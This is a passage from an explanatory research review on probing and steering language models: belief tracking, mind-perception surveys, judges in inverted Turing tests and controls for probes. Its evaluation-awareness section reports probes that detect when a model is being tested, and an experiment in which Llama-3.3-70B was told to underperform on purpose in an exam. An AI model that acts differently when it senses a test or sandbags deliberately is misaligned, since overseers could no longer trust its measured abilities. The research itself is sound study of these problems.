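*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was an early attempt to answer the first question. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" follows the story. If Noor missed the swap, the statement is false, but she believes it.

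Researchers trained probes on the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model, to predict whether a statement was true and whether a character believed it. The best probes were right about 98 per cent of the time on truth and about 78 per cent on belief. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either.

Next they steered Mistral towards "the character believes this, but it is false" and asked it what the characters believed. Without steering, Mistral tended to answer with what was actually true, so it did well when the character had seen the change and badly when she had missed it. Steering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 33 to 66 per cent but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs. Steering in random directions changed either figure by at most two percentage points.

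So the intervention changed the answers, but Mistral may just have become more likely to call any character mistaken. The formulas for sensitivity and response bias can separate that shift from a change in how well the model distinguishes false beliefs from true ones. Let H be the share of false-belief stories in which the model answers that the character is mistaken, and F the same share for true-belief stories. A positive response bias, c, then means that the model is biased against answering that a character is mistaken.

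| Model | True beliefs right | False beliefs right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 1.45 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 0.98 | −0.16 |

These values are rough because some of the steered model's wrong answers were unusable rather than mistaken. But most of the change in Mistral is in its bias. DeepSeek's sensitivity rose more, although the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent.

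Some of the gain from steering comes from correcting the letter of the chosen answer, which has nothing to do with belief. In one story, a cat crushes Juan's tomatoes while he is away. Before steering, Mistral correctly wrote that Juan believed the tomatoes were ripe and perfect, but it labeled this answer with the other option's letter, an error that steering corrected.

The direction carried over to other material, with smaller effects. On ToMi, a set of stories told in short numbered sentences, it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent. It also raised Mistral's accuracy on the false-belief stories from 30 to 40 per cent when the model had to say what a character would do next instead of what she believed.

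### How a model looks up what Carla believes

A probe can show that a model contains information about a belief without showing how the model arrives at it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using very short stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.

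The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat. The attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to the coat and gives the owner the other half, and later looks for the coat whose number matches. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. In the model, the tickets are marks for the order in which things appear in the story:

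1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations for each name and container carry a mark for "first" or "second". Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations for "coffee" carry copies of Carla's mark and the cup's mark, along with a mark of their own for "second drink".
3. When the question arrives, the marks for "Carla" and "cup" are copied to the last token, where the model will write its answer. The model matches them with the copies at "coffee" and brings back the mark for "second drink".
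4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that mark to find the second drink in the story, and copies the word "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories and copied the last token's activations from the second run into the first. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The account predicts this mistake, because in those layers the activations carry "first drink" instead of "tea", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

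This is better evidence than most steering experiments provide, because an intervention that only made the text chattier, or made the model more likely to call people mistaken, would not produce "beer". The result also bears on the third condition for a usable model of human minds, because the altered activations misrepresent what Carla believes and the model's answer contains the same error.

Prakash and colleagues also added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model then formed another mark for who can see whom, and used it to fetch information about the person observed. When they replaced the activations for a sentence saying Bob couldn't see Carla with those for a sentence saying he could, the model's answer about Bob's belief changed from "unknown" to the drink. They suspect that the model fetches Carla's order mark, but their experiments don't settle this.

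Qwen2.5-14B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B go through the same steps. The evidence from new kinds of story is more mixed. In preliminary tests on the collection that Noor's story comes from, Llama-3-70B also used order marks and lookbacks at similar layers, but the marks lay in different directions in its activations. In stories with three characters, all three models answered correctly when nobody could see anybody else, but none did so consistently when the story said who could see whom.

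Much of this machinery would be just as useful for questions that don't mention belief. Answering "What did Carla put in the cup?", for example, would require the same lookup. No character in these two-person stories is ever mistaken, either. Each one knows what a container holds or has no idea. Tracking who can see whom comes closer to reasoning about minds, but the instructions already included the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, so the model only had to apply it.

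### When belief and reality conflict

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how language models keep a person's false belief separate from reality. For example, given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," a capable model answers "blue" when asked what color Anna believes the cup is and "red" when asked what color it actually is.

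In three models with about 7 billion weights, researchers found two separate structures, which they call the *slot* and the *router*. Each is a small set of directions in the activations. The slot holds a colour. The router acts where the question is asked and selects whether the model gives the colour Anna believes is right or the real one. Changing the slot altered answers about reality nearly as much as answers about belief, so the slot doesn't mark a colour as something Anna believes. Changing the router switched the answer between the two colours already in the story.

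They also tested beliefs that the text leaves unstated. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben." The text gives no rule linking what people see to what they believe. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99 per cent of cases. Directions found with stated beliefs also largely controlled these inferred beliefs, and vice versa. The slot worked for materials as well as colours, but all the sentences came from a few templates, so we don't know whether the result would hold in an ordinary story.

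Steele and Wen (2026) report in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that models use the same arrangement for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. If a flower is red in reality but purple in a portrait, the slot holds a colour and the router selects the real flower or the painted one. Since a portrait has no beliefs, the mechanism is not specific to minds.

That is weak evidence against the mind-model explanation, because the same kind of mechanism can store beliefs in one case and other information in another. The connection between what Carol saw and what she thinks would be specific to minds, but it is also where a shortcut is easiest to imagine. A model could answer correctly by giving the colour used by whichever painter comes after the word "sees", without knowing why seeing matters. The reasoning models that failed on transparent containers in the false-belief tests had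 trouble when they had to infer what a character could see.

A judge reading the January transcript has even less information, because no sentence in it states what the witness saw, remembers or believes. Omar has to infer from the cold hands that the witness has mixed up two occasions, and none of these experiments shows a model making that kind of inference.

### Wants and intentions in negotiations

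In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to read speakers' wants from the activations of LLaMA-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They used conversations between real people, in which campers divided up food, water and firewood or strangers haggled over second-hand goods.

At best, ordinary probes identified both campers' priorities correctly in 5 of 100 conversations. A second language model, trained to answer questions about the first one's activations, did so in 46. It also predicted the prices that buyers and sellers had in mind very accurately. But it received the activations for every token in the conversation, which preserve much of the text. It may therefore have inferred what the speakers wanted from the text, rather than from the first model's representation of what they wanted. The speakers also sometimes stated their priorities or prices outright.

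The answers were also inconsistent. On FanToM, a benchmark that asks sets of related questions about who knows what, this method answered every question in a set correctly 25 per cent of the time at best, compared with 87.5 per cent for people.

Jafari and colleagues then altered the activations to strengthen a particular belief, desire or intention, such as the belief that the other camper needs water most, and had the LLaMA model write the next message. Three other language models compared this message with an unsteered one, and chose the one closer to what the real person had written. The steered messages won 63 per cent of the comparisons for one model and 67 per cent for the other. (The abstract and the discussion disagree about which was which.)

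Steering changed the output in a way that plausibly fitted the speaker's aims. But the researchers took those aims from human labels, so steering may have supplied information that the model hadn't worked out. The result is better evidence that a model can use information about what a speaker wants than that it works out such information by itself. The experiment used only the camping negotiations, so it's unclear whether steering would work in other conversations.

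### How people sort minds

Tracking a belief requires knowing who saw what. A judge in an inverted Turing test also needs some idea of which things can have beliefs or feelings, and psychologists have measured how people judge this.

In a survey published in *Science* in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked about 2,400 people to compare 13 entities, two at a time, on 18 mental capacities. They might ask whether a frog or a robot is more able to feel pain. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups capacities whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, and found two groups. *Experience*, the capacity to feel, covers 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy. *Agency*, the capacity to plan and act, covers seven, including self-control, morality and planning.

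Metzgar lists the scores that people's answers gave each entity, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are ten of them:

| Entity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Dead woman | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| God | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Frog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Baby of five months | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Girl of five years | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Adult man | 0.91 | 0.95 |
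| The person answering | 0.97 | 1.00 |

One scale isn't enough to describe how people rated God and the baby. They thought that God could plan but hardly feel, and they thought the reverse of the baby. For most of the other entities, the scores for experience and agency rise together. The rank correlation between the two scores across all 13 entities is about 0.8, so a single scale running from a corpse to an adult human would reproduce much of the map.

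### Comparing a model's map with people's

Metzgar gave the same survey to a base model. A factor analysis of its answers also produced two factors, but they didn't correspond to experience and agency. The first included hunger, rage, joy and pride. The second included planning, morality and self-control, but also some of the capacities that people group under experience.

The first factor looks like experience, but its ranking of the entities had a correlation of −0.14 with people's ranking by experience. The second factor's ranking correlated at 0.72 with people's ranking by experience and at 0.50 with their ranking by agency. People's two rankings are so similar that a factor that measured only how closely an entity resembles a human adult would correlate with both, and that resemblance may be most of what the second factor captures.

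To compare the maps as wholes, Metzgar used a Procrustes analysis, which turns and resizes one map until it fits the other as well as possible. The mismatch that remains is

D = min Σ |xᵢ − sRyᵢ|²,

where xᵢ is the position of entity i on the human map, yᵢ is its position on the model's map, R is a rotation or reflection, and s is a change of scale. The calculation first centres both maps and gives them the same overall size, so D is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for no fit at all. Metzgar found a D of 0.70. A fit this good would arise by chance only about 3 or 4 times in 100, but it leaves most of the pattern unmatched. With only 13 entities, a few unusual placings could also change the result considerably.

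*Machine Theory of Mind and How Large Language Models Mimic Human Mind*, a 2026 preprint, reports a survey in which language models judged 16 entities on 65 capacities. The survey was repeated 178 times, giving 185,120 judgments. The models' answers broadly resembled people's but varied less from one capacity to another. The models also grouped some capacities differently than people do, including those related to feelings and morality.

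Repeating a survey 178 times makes the average answer more precise, but it doesn't show why the capacities are less distinct. A model may lack the finer distinctions, or it may have them but give similar ratings to everything about an entity. The second would be a response bias, and the remedy would be to make the model choose between capacities, as Gray and colleagues made people choose between entities.

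How much mind a model attributes to something also depends on how its developers trained it to talk. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training makes chat models attribute less mind to themselves, to other machines and to animals, with no detectable change in their scores on theory-of-mind tests. A chatbot trained to deny that a dog can feel much may therefore be just as good as before at working out what a person believes.

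### From a map to a verdict

A model could reproduce the human map perfectly even if it had learned only which words are associated with each entity's name. People often write about babies crying, God's plans and robots that feel nothing, and a model trained on such sentences could place all 13 entities correctly. Similarly, Turney's program could rate Flugly as a name for a teddy bear without any experience of teddy bears. The survey names each entity, so the model never has to recognise one from its behaviour.

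A judge has the opposite task of working out from behaviour whether a human or a machine produced it. The fact that humans can feel cold helps only if the judge connects it to a witness who complains about queueing outside in gloves, and uses that connection in its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had definite expectations about how humans and AIs play a guessing game, but couldn't pick out the human from two transcripts. A model that represents different kinds of mind accurately might fail in the same way.

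The belief experiments went further than the surveys here because they altered something inside the model and its answer changed. Metzgar proposes a similar test for mental concepts: removing information about emotion or attention from a model's activations and seeing whether its conversation and its answers to false-belief questions get worse. An equivalent test for the question of who is human would change how much feeling a witness has in the model's internal representation, without changing the transcript, and check whether the verdict changes.

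## Controls that separate the explanations

An experimenter can learn a lot about a judge by changing the transcripts before changing the judge's internals. In most collections, the people type casually and the machines write polished prose, so a judge could succeed by detecting either the kind of writer or the style. To separate the two, the experimenter also needs formal text by people and casual text by machines. Inverse Turing Bench used persona prompts to make its machines write casually, but it did not tell its human witnesses to write formally.

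### Crossing style with source

Suppose we have 100 transcripts of each of the four kinds. Ruth judges by spelling, and Omar judges by whether the witness knows and remembers what a person would. A third judge, Lena, answers "human" whenever the spelling is casual, and considers memory only when it isn't. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual people called human | 90% | 80% | 90% |
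| Formal people called human | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| Casual machines called human | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Formal machines called human | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy on casual people and formal machines | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy on all four kinds | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Effect of source | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Effect of style | 80 | 0 | 45 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −50 |

The last three rows come from the first four. Write HC for the share of casual people that the judge calls human, HF for formal people, and MC and MF for casual and formal machines. Then

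source = ½ [(HC − MC) + (HF − MF)],

style = ½ [(HC − HF) + (MC − MF)],

interaction = (HC − MC) − (HF − MF).

The first two are *main effects*, the average difference each factor makes. The *interaction* is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other.

Ruth would be the best judge of the three on the usual collection. Adding the other two kinds of transcript lowers her accuracy to chance, while Omar does as well as before. Lena's main effects alone would suggest that she always gives some weight to both kinds of evidence, but her interaction effect shows that the writer matters to her only when the text is formal.

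Small interactions need care because, with 100 transcripts of each kind, chance could shift a main effect by about 10 points and an interaction by about 20. An interaction can also appear just because rates cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that being a person and writing casually each raise a judge's impression of humanness by one standard deviation. The judge might then call 98 per cent of people's casual texts human, 84 per cent of their formal texts, 84 per cent of machines' casual texts and 50 per cent of machines' formal texts. The writer would make a difference of 14 points in casual text and 34 in formal text, although the judge only adds the two cues together. Converting the rates with z, as in the formula for sensitivity, removes this false interaction but leaves Lena's interaction.

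A large effect of source rules out a judge that responds only to style, but a detector that recognised machine text could still produce exactly the same column as Omar. Omar responds to the source only because people's replies usually fit human limits and machines' replies usually don't, so the next step is to vary the source and the fit to those limits independently. Half of the people answer unaided, and the other half have a search engine and their old diaries. Half of the machines stick to what one person would know and remember, and the other half answer freely. Casual and formal text are equally common in all four groups.

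Omar might now call 90 per cent of the witnesses human when they keep within human limits and 10 per cent when they don't, whether they are people or machines. He would then be right exactly half the time. The detector might call 90 per cent of the people and 10 per cent of the machines human, and be right 90 per cent of the time. Omar would score much lower in this experiment even though he has the better claim to a model of human minds. The evidence for his model is in the pattern of his mistakes, which are mostly about machines that keep within human limits and people who don't.

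Another test for label association compares two witnesses. One writes "my memory's awful, only human lol" and then gets every date right, and the other mixes up two concerts without remarking on it. A judge that has learned which phrases go with people should rate the first witness as more likely to be human, while Omar should choose the second.

### Probes that detected the format of a test

Research on *evaluation awareness*, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use, shows how easily this kind of confusion arises. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The probe reached an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length alone. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in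 Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that the signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models.

Test prompts are often multiple-choice questions, and people seldom write to a chatbot that way. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's format independently of whether it came from a test. She had a language model rewrite real users' messages in exam format, and used the opening lines of dialogues from another test, MuTual, as casual test prompts. The table shows how often her probes classified each kind of prompt as a test.

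| Probe trained on | Test, exam format | Test, casual | Real use, casual | Real use, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-format tests and casual real use | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe relied on the multiple-choice format, much as Ruth relied on lower case. Rewriting the users' messages in an academic tone, without the exam layout, had almost no effect on its output, so the probe was detecting the layout and not formality in general.

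The second probe appears to do much better, but its result may be inflated. All the casual tests came from MuTual, and Devbunova trained and tested this probe on different parts of the same data, so it could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues without detecting anything that tests have in common. Trying it on casual tests from a source absent from its training would show whether it did.

Her results also come from one model with 8 billion weights, and Nguyen and colleagues had trained their probe differently, on pairs of opposite answers to the same question. She therefore showed that format can make a probe look impressive, but not that it explains their probe's results. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe sometimes mistook real users' maths questions for tests.

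Language models make similar mistakes when they make the judgment themselves. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's four kinds of prompt to a range of open models, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct had scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts, but fell to 0.508 when format no longer revealed the answer. A probe that separates human witnesses from machines could fail in the same way, with polished prose as the misleading cue instead of exam layout.

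Researchers can also avoid the problem when they choose the training examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use.

### Rewriting without adding new clues

Few people write formally in a chat, so an experimenter who wants formal human transcripts will probably have to rewrite casual ones. If rewriting a transcript changes the judge's verdict but not the content, the verdict depended on the wording.

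The rewriting can add its own clues. Devbunova's rewriter sometimes answered the multiple-choice question it had just written. With these answers left in, her first probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After she removed them, it classified 94 to 95 per cent as tests, so the answers had hidden part of the effect she was looking for.

Using a language model to make a person's transcript formal is especially risky when the judge is looking for machines, because the model will add machine wording to the text. If the judge recognised that wording and answered "machine", the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it was responding to the formality. One remedy is to put every transcript through the same rewriter, including those meant to stay casual. For the January transcript, adding capitals and full stops by hand would be safer still.

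Even a harmless paraphrase can change a model's verdict. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote test prompts and real ones in neutral words, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate at telling them apart, while others became more accurate. An experiment on style should therefore rewrite casual text in two ways, once formally and once just as casually, and treat only the difference between the two effects as evidence about style.

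### Holding out machines and topics

A judge trained on labelled transcripts should be tested on kinds of machine that were absent from its training. Hager and colleagues held out dialogues rather than kinds of machine, so DistilBERT had presumably seen every kind of witness in training. Training it on the GPT witnesses and testing it on LLaMA and Eliza would show how much of its accuracy depended on familiarity with particular machines. Holding out topics works the same way. If all the conversations about the Super Bowl are in the test set, the judge can't have learned how this year's machines talk about it.

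Nobody can hold anything out of the training of a finished language model, so newer or obscure machines have to serve instead.

### Comparing mistakes with people's

Two judges who are each right about 70 per cent of transcripts, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent

of them. If a language model agrees with people on 80 per cent, they must be making many of the same mistakes. That would count against a detector like GPTZero, whose method has nothing to do with how people judge. But people and the model might both be trusting slang, as GPT-4o and the displaced people apparently did with the casual witness.

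The comparison is more useful within one cell of the crossed design, such as the casual machines. If the model and the people still mistake the same few machines for humans, casual style can't be the reason, since all of the machines have it. The experimenter could then look at what those machines said about themselves.

### A test based on human memory

In *Are they human?*, Schug and Lake (2026) used a known limit of human memory to detect language models taking part in online psychology studies. Machines can now pass many of the simple challenges that used to expose them, so Schug and Lake looked for tasks that machines do too well to pass as human. They chose serial recall, in which participants repeat a list in order, because human working memory, which holds information briefly while someone uses it, has a small capacity. They fitted cognitive models (mathematical accounts of how a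 mind produces its answers) to the responses. This method could distinguish online participants from language models, even when the language models were told to imitate the limits of human memory.

A recalled list has almost no style, so Ruth couldn't use it to tell the human from the machine, but someone who knew how people forget might. Suppose the list is 7 2 9 4 1 8 3 6 5. One witness answers 7 2 9 1 4 8 6 5, and the other answers 4 2 9 7 1 8 3 5. Both swapped two digits and left one out, but the first witness swapped neighbours and lost a digit late in the middle, while the second swapped the first digit with the fourth. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best and to swap items that are close together, so the first witness is more likely to be the human.

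The psychologists supplied the knowledge of human minds in this experiment. A program that applied their equations would need no more understanding than French's program with its list of average answers. The result shows that knowledge of human limits can separate people from machines when style can't, but it doesn't show whether a language model has that knowledge and uses it. To test this, one could give a language model recalled lists like these and ask which came from a person, then ask it to predict the same person's mistakes on the next list.

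Such a judge could not assume that machines remember perfectly. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports on 15 models that saw a series of letters and had to say whether each one matched the letter N places earlier. Their median d′ fell from 2.57 when N was 1 to 0.52 when it was 6. When N was 2, they wrongly answered "match" for 79 per cent of the letters that had appeared one place too near or too far back, but for only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters. People make that kind of mistake too. These were fairly small models, and repeating a list that is still in the prompt is much easier, so this doesn't conflict with Schug and Lake's result. But since models fail too, the judge has to know how people fail.

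Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, found something similar when they compared 97 people with agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 across 30 short psychological tasks. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not reliably differ from people's, and a classifier given only the scores had an average AUC of 0.55. With measures of how the participants did each task, such as which digits they swapped or whether they changed their choice after a loss, the classifier reached 0.88.

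Some of these measures record patterns of clicking rather than the limits of a mind, and the agents worked from screenshots. Training can also shrink the differences. When Rmus and colleagues trained open models to match the measured human patterns on a task, the average gap fell to 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the untrained agents. On tasks outside that training, the gap was 0.66. Most of the researchers work for a company that verifies whether users are human, so they have an interest in the finding that this is possible.

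### Checking what a probe has learned

A probe is itself a small learning program, and it may learn a task that the network's activations don't solve. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the probe a second task with arbitrary answers. If the real task is to name each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word a random one and keeps it in all sentences, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about English helps with this, so the probe has to memorise the answers. Then

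selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A simple linear probe on ELMo, an older language model, was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe learned the control task almost as well.

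The control's arbitrary labels must be tied to something that recurs across conversations. If each of Metzgar's conversations had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new conversations, and the control score would always be about 50 per cent. But her conversations cover 40 topics, so one could give each topic a random label, for example by labelling every conversation about films "AI". If the probe did as well with these labels as with the real ones, its score of 79.5 per cent on the real labels would be little evidence of how LLaMA represents its partner.

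A more targeted control is to shuffle the real labels within groups that share a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether activations copied from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain did so more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone. All 50 probes still did better with the real labels than with labels shuffled among activations from the same position. Researchers could apply the same control to human and machine witnesses by shuffling the labels among transcripts of the same style, because a probe that detected only style would do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

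*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a control task doesn't measure only memorising, because the activations may identify each word and so make arbitrary answers easier to learn. In its experiments, a probe that seemed the most selective by another measure was the least selective by the control task. So selectivity is useful for spotting a very flexible probe, but it doesn't precisely measure what a network represents.

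Selectivity also can't rule out the style explanation, because style is present in the activations and a probe that detects it may be highly selective. Ruling it out requires comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, like the word counts that matched Chen and colleagues' probes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both such a classifier and the rule of always giving the most common answer.

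The classifier should be as strong as possible. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a classifier that counted short letter strings recognised unsafe prompts better than one that counted words. In casual chat, counting letter strings would also catch misspellings that the classifier had never seen as whole words.

Comparing probes with text classifiers is most informative on texts whose surface features are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a test on 220 deliberately misleading requests, in which the task was to detect what abilities each request called for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79 per cent of the time, and the stronger text classifiers about 62 per cent. A similar result on formal human writing and casual machine writing would be good evidence that a judge's activations contain information about more than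 style.

Probe results also depend on when the probe is applied. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did only slightly better than a text classifier before a model had written out its reasoning, and much better afterwards. The paper concludes that the model had worked out new information while reasoning. But the classifier received only the prompt, while the model had by then also processed its own written reasoning, so a fair comparison would give the classifier that text too.

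When a language model is the judge, researchers can read its activations after the transcript and before the first word of the verdict, so that a probe can't get the answer from the judge's own explanation. Reading early helps less when the instructions state who the partner is, as Metzgar's did, because any text classifier could find the label there. In that case, the probe would have to work on descriptions absent from its training, such as "a nurse from Leeds" and "a customer-service program".

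### Changing the activations

A steering experiment needs random directions for comparison, preferably a hundred rather than one, to show the range of effects expected by chance. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers along a direction for evaluation awareness. This changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, and random directions reproduced none of the effects.

Random directions are an easy control to beat because most of them don't correspond to anything the model uses. Directions with some other meaning are harder to beat. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on purpose in an exam, which lowered its score from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. They then steered it with directions that a separate program had found and labelled, to see how much of the loss they could recover. The best direction recovered 25 per cent of the loss, but one labelled as Japanese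 emoticons and cute expressions recovered 21.8 per cent. If they had tried only a direction labelled "deception" and some random ones, the label would have looked much more informative than it was.

Swapping activations between matched transcripts avoids artificial pushes, because every value comes from text the model has processed. Prakash and colleagues used this method to trace how a model represents Carla's belief about the cup. To test a judge, researchers could prepare the January transcript with and without the mix-up, each in a casual and a formal version. Copying activations from a run with the mix-up into a run without it should move a judge like Omar towards "human". A judge like Ruth should respond only to a swap between casual and formal.

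The experimenter should copy activations from the point where the witness makes the mix-up, and from several layers. Activations just before the answer may contain only the verdict, so copying them would transfer it regardless of how the judge had reached it. For comparison, the experimenter should make the same swap between two transcripts that both lack the mix-up, which should change very little.

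The judge might still be reacting to "oh wait" as a phrase that people use. To test this, one can make the swap and then ask the judge when the witness was cold. If the swap changes both that answer and the verdict, the copied activations carry more than a sign that the witness is human.

### Damaging the representation

The most demanding control is to remove the judge's supposed model of minds and see which abilities the judge loses. If the judge relies on that model, it should become worse both at telling people from machines and at working out what somebody believes, but keep its other skills. This tests Harding's condition that the network uses the information, and the condition that the same structure serves several tasks.

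In the simplest case, the structure is a single direction u of length 1. One can remove it with

h′ = h − (u·h)u.

In the earlier two-number example, h was (2, 1) and the probe's weights, u, were (0.6, −0.8), which have length 1. u·h is 0.4, so h′ is (1.76, 1.32). u·h′ is then 0, and the probe can no longer distinguish the two classes. A real structure would probably span many directions at several layers.

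The tests should include a set of transcripts that balances style against source, and stories about both false and true beliefs. Some of the other skills tested should be close to belief reasoning but not involve minds. Questions about the colour of a painted flower are ideal, because models seem to answer them with the same machinery as questions about Anna's belief. If accuracy falls as much on these questions as on the belief questions, the damaged part wasn't specific to minds. The model should also still be able to do arithmetic, handle grammar and tell casual from formal text. Removing the same number of other directions, including one for style, should not produce the same pattern.

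None of the experiments described so far does all of this. Metzgar's proposal to remove mental concepts would do part of it. The experiment by Nayan and colleagues is similar in that one intervention affected several tasks and random ones didn't, and they recommend checking that harmless skills survive. But it concerned test awareness. On one task, steering also made the model label every real-use prompt a test, which looks more like a shift in response bias than a change in its ability to tell tests from real use. A damage experiment should therefore report d′ as well as accuracy.

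Altering a model's activations can make it a worse judge only if it starts out better than chance. Outsiders can't alter the activations of the two best language models on Inverse Turing Bench, and Qwen 3.6, which Hager and colleagues ran on their own server, did no better than chance. Training an open model on labelled transcripts would raise its score, but might do so by teaching it to recognize style.

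If the damage has no effect, the model may have no usable representation of minds, or the experimenter may have removed the wrong thing or not enough. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study that found more than 800 directions at right angles to one another, each of which made a model write code. If beliefs are duplicated as widely, removing one direction would leave many others. Training a new probe on the damaged activations would help check whether this had happened. If the probe could still recover what the witness believed, the information had survived, and the null result would not show whether the judge needs it.

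A result in which belief reasoning collapsed but judging did not would be much more informative. It would show that the damage had worked, and that the judge could tell people from machines without the part it uses to work out what they believe. If judging got worse and belief reasoning stayed intact, the removed structure would probably have been one for sorting transcripts.
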